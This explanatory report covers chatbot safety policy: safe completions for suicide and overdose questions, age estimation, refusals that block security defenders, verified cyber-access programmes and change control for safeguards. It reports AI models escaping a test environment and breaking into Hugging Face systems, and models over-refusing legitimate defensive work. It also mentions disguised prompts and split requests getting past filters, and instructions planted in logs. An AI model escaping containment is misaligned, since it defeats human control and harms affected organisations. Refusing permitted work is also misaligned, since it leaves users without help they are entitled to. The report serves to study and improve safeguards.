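| Full answer with the lethal dose | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Emergency advice without the dose | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Emergency advice with a hint about the dose | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The bare refusal gets the lowest combined score, so training steers the model away from it. But the response that hints at the dose scores slightly higher than the safer advice, because when the scores are multiplied, extra helpfulness can make up for a small loss of safety. The graders therefore have to give a very low safety score to any detail that could help kill someone.

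OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old policy, models refused prompts that looked like requests for advice on committing a crime. Now they should consider whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so they can answer a question about car thieves with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should decline and disengage, even if the question is general. That rule suits someone who wants to blow up a building, but a suicidal user who states a clear intent needs the system to stay engaged.

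### How well safe completions worked

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5, which had safe-completion training. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged pairs of replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Replies judged safe | Comparisons in which its reply was more helpful |
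|---|---|---|
| Test model with refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model with safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

Comparing the two test models gives better evidence than comparing GPT-5 with o3, because GPT-5 also differed from o3 in many other ways. The gain between the test models was mostly in helpfulness, and the researchers describe their safety as matched. The remaining failures were less serious, and reviewers rated a third fewer replies clearly unsafe. They still judged one reply in ten unsafe or borderline unsafe.

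Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. Safety improved on dual-use prompts, though the test model with safe completions did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. Some of the gain in helpfulness under automated grading comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. The human reviewers did not use that scale and still preferred the new replies.

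The results provide little evidence about suicidal users. The automated test results cover four categories (illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information), and the human reviewers assessed only the first. The reviewers were also judging other people's questions at leisure, whereas someone in a crisis might find a long list of alternatives hard to use.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It keeps the model refusing the same requests, but adjusts the model's internal activity so that a refusal includes an explanation and constructive alternatives. This seems a better fit for questions about suicide methods, where the system should withhold the same information every time.

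### What later models and the 2026 Model Spec changed

A grader that evaluates one reply at a time can miss a risk that builds up over time. A user might write on Monday about losing a job and feeling like a burden, and on Tuesday ask an ordinary-sounding question about a medicine. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an extension of safe completions for such cases. A separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

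OpenAI reported that an update increased safe responses in long, deliberately difficult conversations by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. When the signs of risk were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, but a rate that rises by half cannot have started above two-thirds, so at least a third of replies in the long suicide and self-harm tests fell short before the update.

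The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors. A false note that someone had been suicidal could make ChatGPT withhold ordinary medical information from them for as long as the note lasts. In OpenAI's tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent among them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want, and defaults on supporting human agency.

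*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in practice, with the firmest prohibitions unchanged. According to the new text, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model should point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but leave the decision to the user. This is sound advice for the person leaving an abusive partner, who knows best when it is safe to go.

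The principle is harder to apply to suicide, because a person in crisis may want something different a day later. A system can respect someone's choices without supplying a method, but respect does count against lecturing them or contacting others without good reason. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases like this one.

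### Evidence on how chatbots handle a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society reported that this was about 1.2 million of more than 800 million weekly users. About 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

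The base-rate problem applies here too. In a million messages, about 500 would show these signs. Suppose a detector catches 450 of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, or about 1,000. Fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. That is acceptable if the system only adds a helpline number to its answer, but a mistaken message to a parent or employer could do real damage. A designer should therefore set a low threshold for offering help and a much higher one for telling anyone else.

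OpenAI also tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated graders found that 91 per cent of its replies met the company's standards, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians reviewed 630 replies and found 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. But across the mental health reviews, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The 91 per cent therefore measures how often the model met OpenAI's own standards, which some clinicians would dispute.

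OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of its model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, then give a prohibited answer many messages later. The company also said that its classifiers had missed some harmful content because they underestimated its severity. Two months later, it reported over 95 per cent reliability in a new test of long conversations, but the 2026 results show that problems persisted in other long conversations.

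One remedy OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* is a plan to route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which spend longer working out a reply. This reverses the usual fallback to a weaker model, which is sensible when the user may be an attacker but not when the user is in crisis and needs a more careful model.

Independent tests have been less favourable. Moen (2026), in *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a review published by an app company, reports that none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for crisis response. A consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only four of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 58 per cent, but even 58 per cent would be poor for a crisis banner.

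The charity Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. Testers posed as 13-year-olds on accounts linked to a parent, and even an hour of messages about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder triggered no parental alert (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). Some other guardrails worked. The charity found failures in five key areas and rated the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

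In December 2026, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that 82 per cent of ChatGPT's responses to teen accounts were harmful once its researchers disguised the risky prompts. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), parental alerts also varied across the four countries tested. The 82 per cent figure shows how easily a determined teenager could get past the safeguards, but not how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

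These tests count harmful answers and missed alerts. There is less evidence on refusals to medical questions. Fable 5's early safeguards rerouted or interrupted 264 of the 500 health questions that Adiniaev and colleagues tested, but the study did not measure the effect on anyone's health.

### What the lawsuits allege

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

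Families have also brought private suits, including one alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. According to OpenAI, a court has brought some of the mental health cases together in a single California proceeding.

These allegations come from a complaint, which gives only one side's account. OpenAI's statement about long conversations is better evidence that its safeguards can weaken, because the company was admitting a fault. But it does not establish that a weakened safeguard caused any particular death. To show that, a plaintiff would need the conversation and evidence of what else was happening in the person's life.

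The lawsuits may also push developers towards refusing more, because a family can take the transcript of a harmful answer to court but would have little evidence connecting a refusal to later harm.

### Age estimation

Stricter rules for teenagers let a developer protect minors without restricting every adult, but only if it knows who is a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would start estimating users' ages. Since August, OpenAI has automatically applied ChatGPT for Teens to users it detects as under 18. This version avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

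OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system predicts a user's age from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of their account. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave. The teen version reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting.

The published error rate is for minors, whom the system classified as adults about 12 per cent of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sherwood News. The Decoder puts the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million, so at that rate some 12 million of them would get the adult version. The system may have improved since then.

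The help page says that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate for adults. Even a low rate would affect many people. If ChatGPT had 700 million adult users and misjudged 2 per cent of them, 14 million adults would get the teen version. If it also correctly identified 88 million minors, those adults would make up about one in seven of the teen version's users. Lowering the threshold to catch more minors would also put more adults in the teen version.

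An adult who wants to correct the error has to prove their age to Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only the date of birth or age information. Users whom the system moved from the adult to the teen version can verify their age at any time, but verification is not available for every account.

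TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who resented having to hand over more personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI had conceded that identity checks were "a privacy compromise for adults" but considered the tradeoff worthwhile.

Identity checks can be a heavier burden for users at risk. Someone who has fled an abusive partner may have left their passport behind and may be afraid to send a photo of their face to an unfamiliar company. If a teenager's abuser is a parent, an alert to the linked account could reach that parent. Both the teen and adult versions should therefore offer help with an overdose, suicidal thoughts or being tracked without an identity check. The adult version also needs strong crisis safeguards, since millions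 of teenagers may be using it.

### Stricter blocking or fuller answers

One argument for stricter blocking is that death is irreversible, while a suicidal crisis often passes. A short delay in finding a method may save a life, and most other people who ask lose little if refused. Detection is also unreliable. Classifiers have underestimated severity, safeguards have weakened over long conversations, and disguised prompts often succeeded in the teen tests. Always withholding method details protects people whose distress the system fails to notice. Fowler goes further and wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the teen version.

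The case for fuller answers is that people ask a chatbot partly because they cannot or will not ask anyone else. If it refuses, they may turn to a forum or a less careful model. Blocking every message that contains an alarming word also fails people who need information quickly, such as a parent who finds an empty pill packet or someone searching for a hidden tracker. Clinicians disagree about what makes a good reply, which is another reason not to impose one rigid script.

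How strict a safeguard should be depends on the request. Details of suicide methods have little legitimate use in a general chat service, so strict blocking makes sense there, provided the system keeps talking with the user. For questions about overdoses and tracking, most of the useful information is separate from the dangerous information, so refusing the whole question withholds a lot of help for little extra protection. These distinctions would still matter if ChatGPT were restricted to adults. If age estimation still missed 12 per cent of minors, those teenagers would stay in the adult version without the teen protections.

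A team can test its own system by writing realistic versions of all three requests, including some in which the user never mentions being in danger, and placing each one at the start and near the end of long conversations. Clinicians and domestic violence specialists should then check every reply for details that could help someone cause harm. They should also check that it tells a person in danger what to do next, because a bare refusal would pass the first check without doing so.

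## How to serve security defenders whose requests look like attacks

Security defenders study attacks to stop them, so they send AI systems the same malicious code and commands that an attacker might. A safeguard that checks only this material can block the investigation of a break-in. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online.

### Hugging Face's investigation

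OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, leaving a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the company used AI agents to analyse the log. The agents reconstructed a timeline, listed the passwords and keys the models had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

The security team first tried leading commercial models hosted by their developers, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused a large part of the work. Anthropic classifies analysing logs and taking malware apart as benign uses of Fable 5, so at least some of these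 refusals were probably errors by its own standards.

The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Hugging Face ran this one on its own machines. That also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face reported that it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It did not say how long the refusals had delayed the work, so the case shows that safeguards obstructed a legitimate investigation but not that they made the damage worse. The company added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

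A long log is especially likely to trigger a block, because one alarming entry can stop the whole request. Suppose 1 per cent of the 17,000 entries, scattered at random, would each trigger a classifier.

| Entries in each request | Requests blocked | Entries left unanalysed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 170 |
| 10 | 9.6% | About 1,600 |
| 100 | 63% | About 10,800 |

Splitting the log into smaller requests gets more of it past the safeguards, but the model then sees each action without the actions around it. The 170 entries still blocked may be the most important, since they probably contain the attack code. Thousands of small requests could also look like misuse, because attackers split forbidden tasks into harmless-looking pieces. An intruder could plant alarming text throughout the log, as in the hospital example.

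### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from someone with permission to do the work. The three models tested refused 12.2 per cent of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 6.6 per cent.

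| Task | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis is consistent with Hugging Face's experience. The researchers assigned each prompt to the first category whose keywords it matched, checking malware first and logs last, so a request to find malware in a log would count as malware analysis.

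The 43.8 per cent refusal rate for system hardening may be too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching the replies for set phrases, including "potentially malicious", so a helpful answer about blocking potentially malicious traffic would count as a refusal. The category may also be small, since 43.8 per cent could be as few as seven prompts out of 16.

Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The phrase search had marked 100 of them as refusals, but the researchers counted 70, and the two methods agreed on 80 per cent of replies. These figures imply that 35 of the marked replies were not refusals and that the search missed five real ones. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their rates as upper bounds. The overall rate is less certain to be one, because most replies in the full set were not marked, and if 5 per cent of those were refusals, they would roughly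 cancel out the false alarms.

Prompts in which users said they had permission, for example by mentioning the competition or their defending team, were refused 21.8 per cent of the time, against 11.6 per cent for the rest. This comparison is observational, and students may have mentioned their permission mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous. In that case, the requests themselves could explain the higher refusal rate.

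The researchers tried to separate the two by having a language model remove the claims of permission and then resending the prompts. Refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. But the researchers describe rewording only the refused prompts, and a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so some of the drop could have come from asking twice. A fairer test would also resend the original prompts unchanged.

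### What the embedding analysis adds

Campbell and colleagues also examined whether particular words triggered the refusals. Prompts containing any of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for the others. These rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained such a word and that they account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had another cause.

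The researchers therefore converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a simple program to predict refusals from the embeddings and tested it on prompts it had not seen. They measured how often the program gave a refused prompt a higher risk score than an answered one, where guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.827 using the embeddings, compared with 0.572 using the attack words and claims of permission together.

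Refused prompts also tended to have similar embeddings. On average, 32.7 per cent of a refused prompt's ten nearest neighbours were also refused, compared with 12.3 per cent of an answered prompt's. The models seem to have learned to refuse prompts with a range of related meanings, which covers both attacks and defence against them. If so, a defender who replaces "exploit" with a milder word will often get the same refusal. The analysis predicts refusals well but does not establish what the models respond to, because an embedding also reflects a prompt's subject and style.

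All three models date from 2024, and newer evidence is limited. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates, but gave no figures. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards can block legitimate defence, and published a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with its standard safeguards. Those requests are closer to attacks than most of the students' were, so the result is only weak evidence of how often models refuse everyday defensive work.

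### Why a stated purpose cannot settle the matter

An attacker can claim to be a defender as easily as a real defender can. Suppose that 1,000 people ask about a piece of malicious code, of whom 990 are defenders and ten are attackers. If half of each group claim to have permission, 1 per cent of those making the claim are attackers, the same share as among all 1,000, so the claim doesn't help the provider tell attackers from defenders.

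A claim of permission can even be evidence that the person making it is an attacker. In the competition data, only about 6 per cent of prompts included such a claim. If 6 per cent of the 990 defenders claim permission but half of the 10 attackers do, about 59 defenders and five attackers make the claim. Attackers are then nearly 8 per cent of the people claiming permission, compared with 1 per cent of all users. A model that treats the claim as a warning sign could be right on average and still be wrong about every student in the competition. If developers trained models to trust the claim instead, more attackers would make it.

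Evidence that is hard to fake works better. Suppose 90 per cent of the defenders pass an identity check and only 1 per cent of the attackers do. Among the people who pass, about one in 8,900 is an attacker, so the provider can safely loosen its safeguards for them. But the people who have not passed are 99 defenders and about ten attackers, so one in 11 is an attacker, up from one in 100. Verification therefore gives the provider a reason to be stricter with the defenders who are left out.

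A provider can also help unverified defenders by judging the answer instead of the request, as OpenAI does with safe completions. If a defender asked about the log of a break-in, such a safeguard could allow a timeline, which would be of little use to an attacker, but withhold a working copy of the attack code, which could be valuable.

### How verified access works

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosen their cybersecurity safeguards for users they have checked. Anthropic's programme has three levels, and OpenAI's, Daybreak, has two. The table covers the four levels that most applicants would consider. It is based on Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, and on OpenAI's help pages.

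| | Anthropic Defense Access | Anthropic Red Team Access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Organisations | Adults and organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Photo ID; for organisations, registration details too | The same, plus proof of security testing work and staff background checks | Identity, intended use and risk | The organisation's skills, intended use and risk |
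| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None given | None given |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Arranged separately | Arranged separately |
| Intended work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Advanced research on flaws, authorised test attacks |

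Anthropic's third level, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids by attacking them. Anthropic reviews applications for this level with the US government and sets no target for how long the reviews take.

Applicants to Anthropic's programme need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic, the contractor Persona collects and holds both, and does not accept digital driving licences, student cards or temporary paper IDs. Organisations must also confirm that they use secure logins and that, at least every seven days, they replace their API keys (the codes that let software use an account).

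Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. In August 2026, OpenAI did not allow retries or appeals after a failed verification. It had also removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of an error in its verification process, and reapplying did not guarantee that they would regain it. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Organisations should therefore check regularly that their access still works.

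In most products, an administrator still has to assign access to particular staff or projects after it is approved. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users, and every administrator counts towards the limit. If an organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within the limit. A manager who adds responders during an attack could therefore cut off the whole team.

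Providers keep customers' requests to look for misuse, but this creates another copy of whatever the defender sends. An incident log may contain live passwords, so the team should cancel them or remove them from the log before sending it. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from keeping their data, but by October, organisations with an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models could join for internal work without data retention.

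### What verification unlocks

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the access levels with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, it wrote the exploit and a practice server to test it on, but would not attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialists, also built the attack and used it to break into a test service.

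The lower level, Daybreak Blue, can make little difference to advanced work. In OpenAI's August test, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent. Blue removes the separate filters around the model, but the model's training still makes it refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, had a completion rate of 95.0 per cent.

Newer models may also have tighter limits. By late November, Blue users had standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and needed Red to loosen them. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher may have to choose between the newest model and fewer refusals. Both companies warn that their safeguards may block some legitimate requests even from approved users.

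Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology, which gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for internal research and development. Joining the cybersecurity programme does not loosen the biology safeguards. A hospital treating poisoned patients is not doing security work or, strictly speaking, research, so it should ask Anthropic whether clinical use qualifies before relying on the life sciences programme.

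### Who is left out

Some people who need access do not think of themselves as security specialists. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026) is a developer's account of asking Claude Code to look for simple security improvements in a product they worked on. Claude Code found a problem that could be fixed in one line, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The developer objected to the waiting time, the data retention and the identity check, and finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in Europe. Anthropic does not require verification for ordinary secure coding, so this may have been a false block.

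Many small organisations call in an outside firm when they are attacked. Anthropic's standard approval covers only a firm's own systems, so the firm needs separate approval to work for customers. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications in about a week. OpenAI also limits Daybreak to internal use and directs companies that serve customers to a partner programme. An organisation with a response firm on contract should ask whether the firm has approval for customer work.

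Cost can also be a barrier, because Anthropic's free plan does not include the programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services. That could help a local water company, though the company would still have to arrange access before an attack.

Hugging Face might have been able to get access in time. In July, Anthropic offered its programme for Opus and Sonnet, but not for Fable. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention an application. The intrusion lasted about four days, so a team that applied after its first refusal could have spent half of that time waiting, even at today's two-day target.

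### What a stolen verified account would permit

A thief who takes over a verified account gets its looser safeguards and looks like a trusted customer to the provider. Judging by OpenAI's test, a thief with an ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol account could expect help with about one or two of every 100 advanced requests, compared with 95 for a thief with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. A stolen Blue account would be little more useful than an ordinary one for those requests, but it could still help with lower-risk work that the ordinary filters block.

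Defenders' accounts are also unusually exposed, because defenders use them while an intruder may be inside their network. The intruder at Hugging Face collected credentials. An intruder could also take the API key for a company's verified account if the company stored it on an affected machine.

Replacing keys every week gives limited protection. A key stolen at a random point in its seven-day life works for another three and a half days on average, unless someone cancels it. That is nearly as long as the Hugging Face intrusion lasted. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys for Defense Access and will require phishing-resistant logins. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key since September.

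Neither measure stops a dishonest employee who logs in normally. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce that risk, and monitoring may catch misuse that still occurs. Because monitoring depends on keeping records, a provider that exempts a customer from data retention is less likely to notice a stolen account.

### The "safety penalty" and the providers' case

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), of Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that model refusals hinder defenders but that attackers can avoid them. When a model refuses a request, an analyst has to do the work by hand, while an attacker can use an open-weight model with few restrictions or remove its safety training. Bianco adds that open-weight models reason nearly as well as hosted ones, so defenders who use hosted models accept the restrictions without getting much better results.

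Bianco recommends that an organisation have the final say over what its AI system may do, which he calls operational sovereignty. The organisation would keep a backup for when its main model refuses, or use a model that does not refuse at all.

The Hugging Face case supports only part of this argument. Bianco says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but Hugging Face has not said how long any delay lasted. The intruder was also a group of OpenAI models under test, not a criminal using an open-weight model, so the case is poor evidence about which tools attackers choose.

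The providers argue that the abilities that help defenders also help attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a limited period in which defenders can get advanced AI before powerful attack tools become widely available. Verified access is meant to give defenders that head start. If a provider removed the safeguards for everyone, attackers would get the same models at the same time as defenders.

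Much of the disagreement depends on how far open-weight models are behind hosted ones. If they are nearly as good, a defender loses little by switching to one, but blocking attackers on hosted models also prevents little harm. If they are well behind, both the safeguards and a defender's access to the hosted model matter more. The gap can vary by task. An open-weight model may be good enough to organize a log but much worse at finding an unknown flaw, so a team should test it on both tasks.

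Both sides have commercial interests. Cisco sells security products and, through Talos, incident response, so it benefits when companies worry about their defences. It is also an OpenAI partner, and one of its executives praised GPT-5.5 in the company's May announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from defenders who use their models, and verification gives those customers a reason to stay. Clem Delangue is chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is built around open models. He argues in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that responders cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged. The log is better evidence than any of these opinions, because a defender can run a similar one through each model and count the refusals.

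### What to arrange before an incident

Preparing in advance can save far more time than using a faster model. In this example, the analysis takes four hours on a hosted model and six on a local one. The team spends an hour discovering that its requests are blocked. Approval takes two days, and setting up a local model from scratch takes one. The approval time is Anthropic's target, and the other figures are invented.

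| What the team has arranged | Time until the analysis is finished |
|---|---|
| Verified access that works | 4 hours |
| A tested local model, used after the hosted one refuses | 7 hours |
| Nothing, so it sets up a local model | 31 hours |
| Nothing, so it applies for verified access | 53 hours |

An organisation should apply for verified access now, through the account its responders will use, and switch it on. It should keep some user places free and make sure someone on every shift can assign them. A responder should then send a realistic request to each model the team plans to use, because approval for one model may not cover another.

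The security team should also prepare a model that no outside provider can block, as Hugging Face advises. The team needs to test the model and install it on machines separate from the main network, so that an intruder in the network does not also reach the model. A smaller organisation could have an outside company host an open-weight model, but it should check that company's rules on malicious code and data retention. In either case, the analysis agents should have permission to read the logs but not to change live systems, since an intruder may have planted instructions in the logs.

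The best rehearsal is to run the log of an old incident, with working passwords removed, through both the hosted and local models. The team should record how long each model takes and how many entries it leaves unanalysed, then check a sample of the results by hand. The team should also save the request number and time of every refusal, because OpenAI's support staff ask for them when a customer reports a wrongful block. At least two people should practise analysing the most important entries without AI, in case neither model works during a real incident.

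## How to patch a safeguard and keep the case for reliability valid

Even if a team has tested its models and arranged its access in advance, the provider may have changed a classifier by the time the team needs them. Providers have to patch their safeguards because people keep finding jailbreaks. But the team tested the old version, and the new one may block different requests.

### How an assurance argument works

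An assurance argument explains, with evidence, why a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (Mohamad, 2021) describes the usual structure. Engineers start with a broad claim and break it into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result. They also write down their reasoning, assumptions and the conditions under which each claim should hold.

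A hospital might claim that its assistant gives toxicologists a usable answer in time. A smaller claim supporting this would be that the classifier rarely blocks their questions, and the evidence might be a test in which it blocked none of 300. The reasoning assumes that the test questions resemble the ones staff will ask, and that staff will use the same classifier the hospital tested. Once the provider patches the classifier, the second assumption is false, and the hospital no longer has evidence that toxicologists will get their answers, though they may still get them.

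Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, outline such an argument for a device such as a hospital infusion pump. The argument includes a claim that the customer receives a device equivalent to the one the evaluators tested. They warn that "small" changes to digital systems can make this claim hard to support. Unlike a pump, which a hospital receives once, a hosted classifier is something an AI provider can change between one question and the next.

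The argument would also stop being valid if the safeguard were never patched. Bloomfield and colleagues make separate claims about the device now and in the future. The claim about the future has to cover attackers who become more capable while the defences stay the same. As attackers improve, an unpatched classifier protects less well against misuse, even though its false-block rate doesn't change.

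### Change rules for cars

Mohamad, Åström and colleagues (2020) explain in *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* that under the car safety standard ISO 26262, a manufacturer may release a product only with enough evidence of its functional safety. The standard also requires engineers to analyse a proposed change before they make it, to work out which safety requirements it affects and which tests they must repeat. *Analysis on Impact of SUMS(R156) Update on Functional Safety* applies this kind of analysis to software updates.

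United Nations regulation R155 requires carmakers to manage vulnerabilities throughout a vehicle's life, and R156 requires them to manage software updates over the same period. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the manufacturer to consider whether existing test results still cover the vehicle after an update. The manufacturer also records each update's purpose, the functions it may affect, any effect on the vehicle's approval, and confirmation that it passed its tests. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, describes identification numbers that link a vehicle's software to the regulations it must meet. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* names ISO 24089, on software update engineering, as the closest standard to R156.

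Following these rules takes time. According to *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026), conventional updates often need months of renewed testing, during which attackers can still exploit the flaw.

### Patching a controller without delaying the brakes

Patchlings is a system for patching a car controller's software while it runs. Liu and colleagues, from the University of California, Irvine, and the parts maker Bosch, designed it to limit what a patch can affect, so that engineers have less to retest.

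Developers add placeholders to the functions in the original software. When a task, such as controlling the brakes, reaches a placeholder, a short check determines whether that task has a patch. Several tasks may use the same function, but only those that need the patch run it. The others keep running the code that the engineers have already tested.

A patch can also disturb other tasks by taking too long, so each task has a time reserve. For example, an unpatched task with a reserve of 10 microseconds (µs) waits for 10 µs each time it runs. If a patch needs up to 6 µs, the task waits for only 4, so its total time stays the same. A 12 µs patch would exceed the reserve, and the engineers would have to recheck the timing of the whole system.

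Patchlings stores each new patch after the previous ones and erases nothing during normal operation. Erasing part of the controller's memory blocks the memory for almost 6,000 µs, too long for a brake task that must finish within 500 µs. Liu and colleagues took their measurements on a car-grade test board with two operating systems.

| Measurement | FreeRTOS | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in software size | 6.45% | 6.34% |
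| Delay at a placeholder when the task has no patch | 2.1 µs | 1.5 µs |
| Delay at a placeholder when the task has patches | 3.9 µs | Up to 3.3 µs |
| Time that storing a patch blocks the memory | 69 µs | 44 µs |

In a simulated braking system, the brake task never missed its deadline when an unrelated, less urgent task was patched. Patchlings also fixed seven known security flaws. These fixes took 3 to 288 per cent longer to run than ordinary ones, though the slowest took only 6 µs instead of 1.6 µs.

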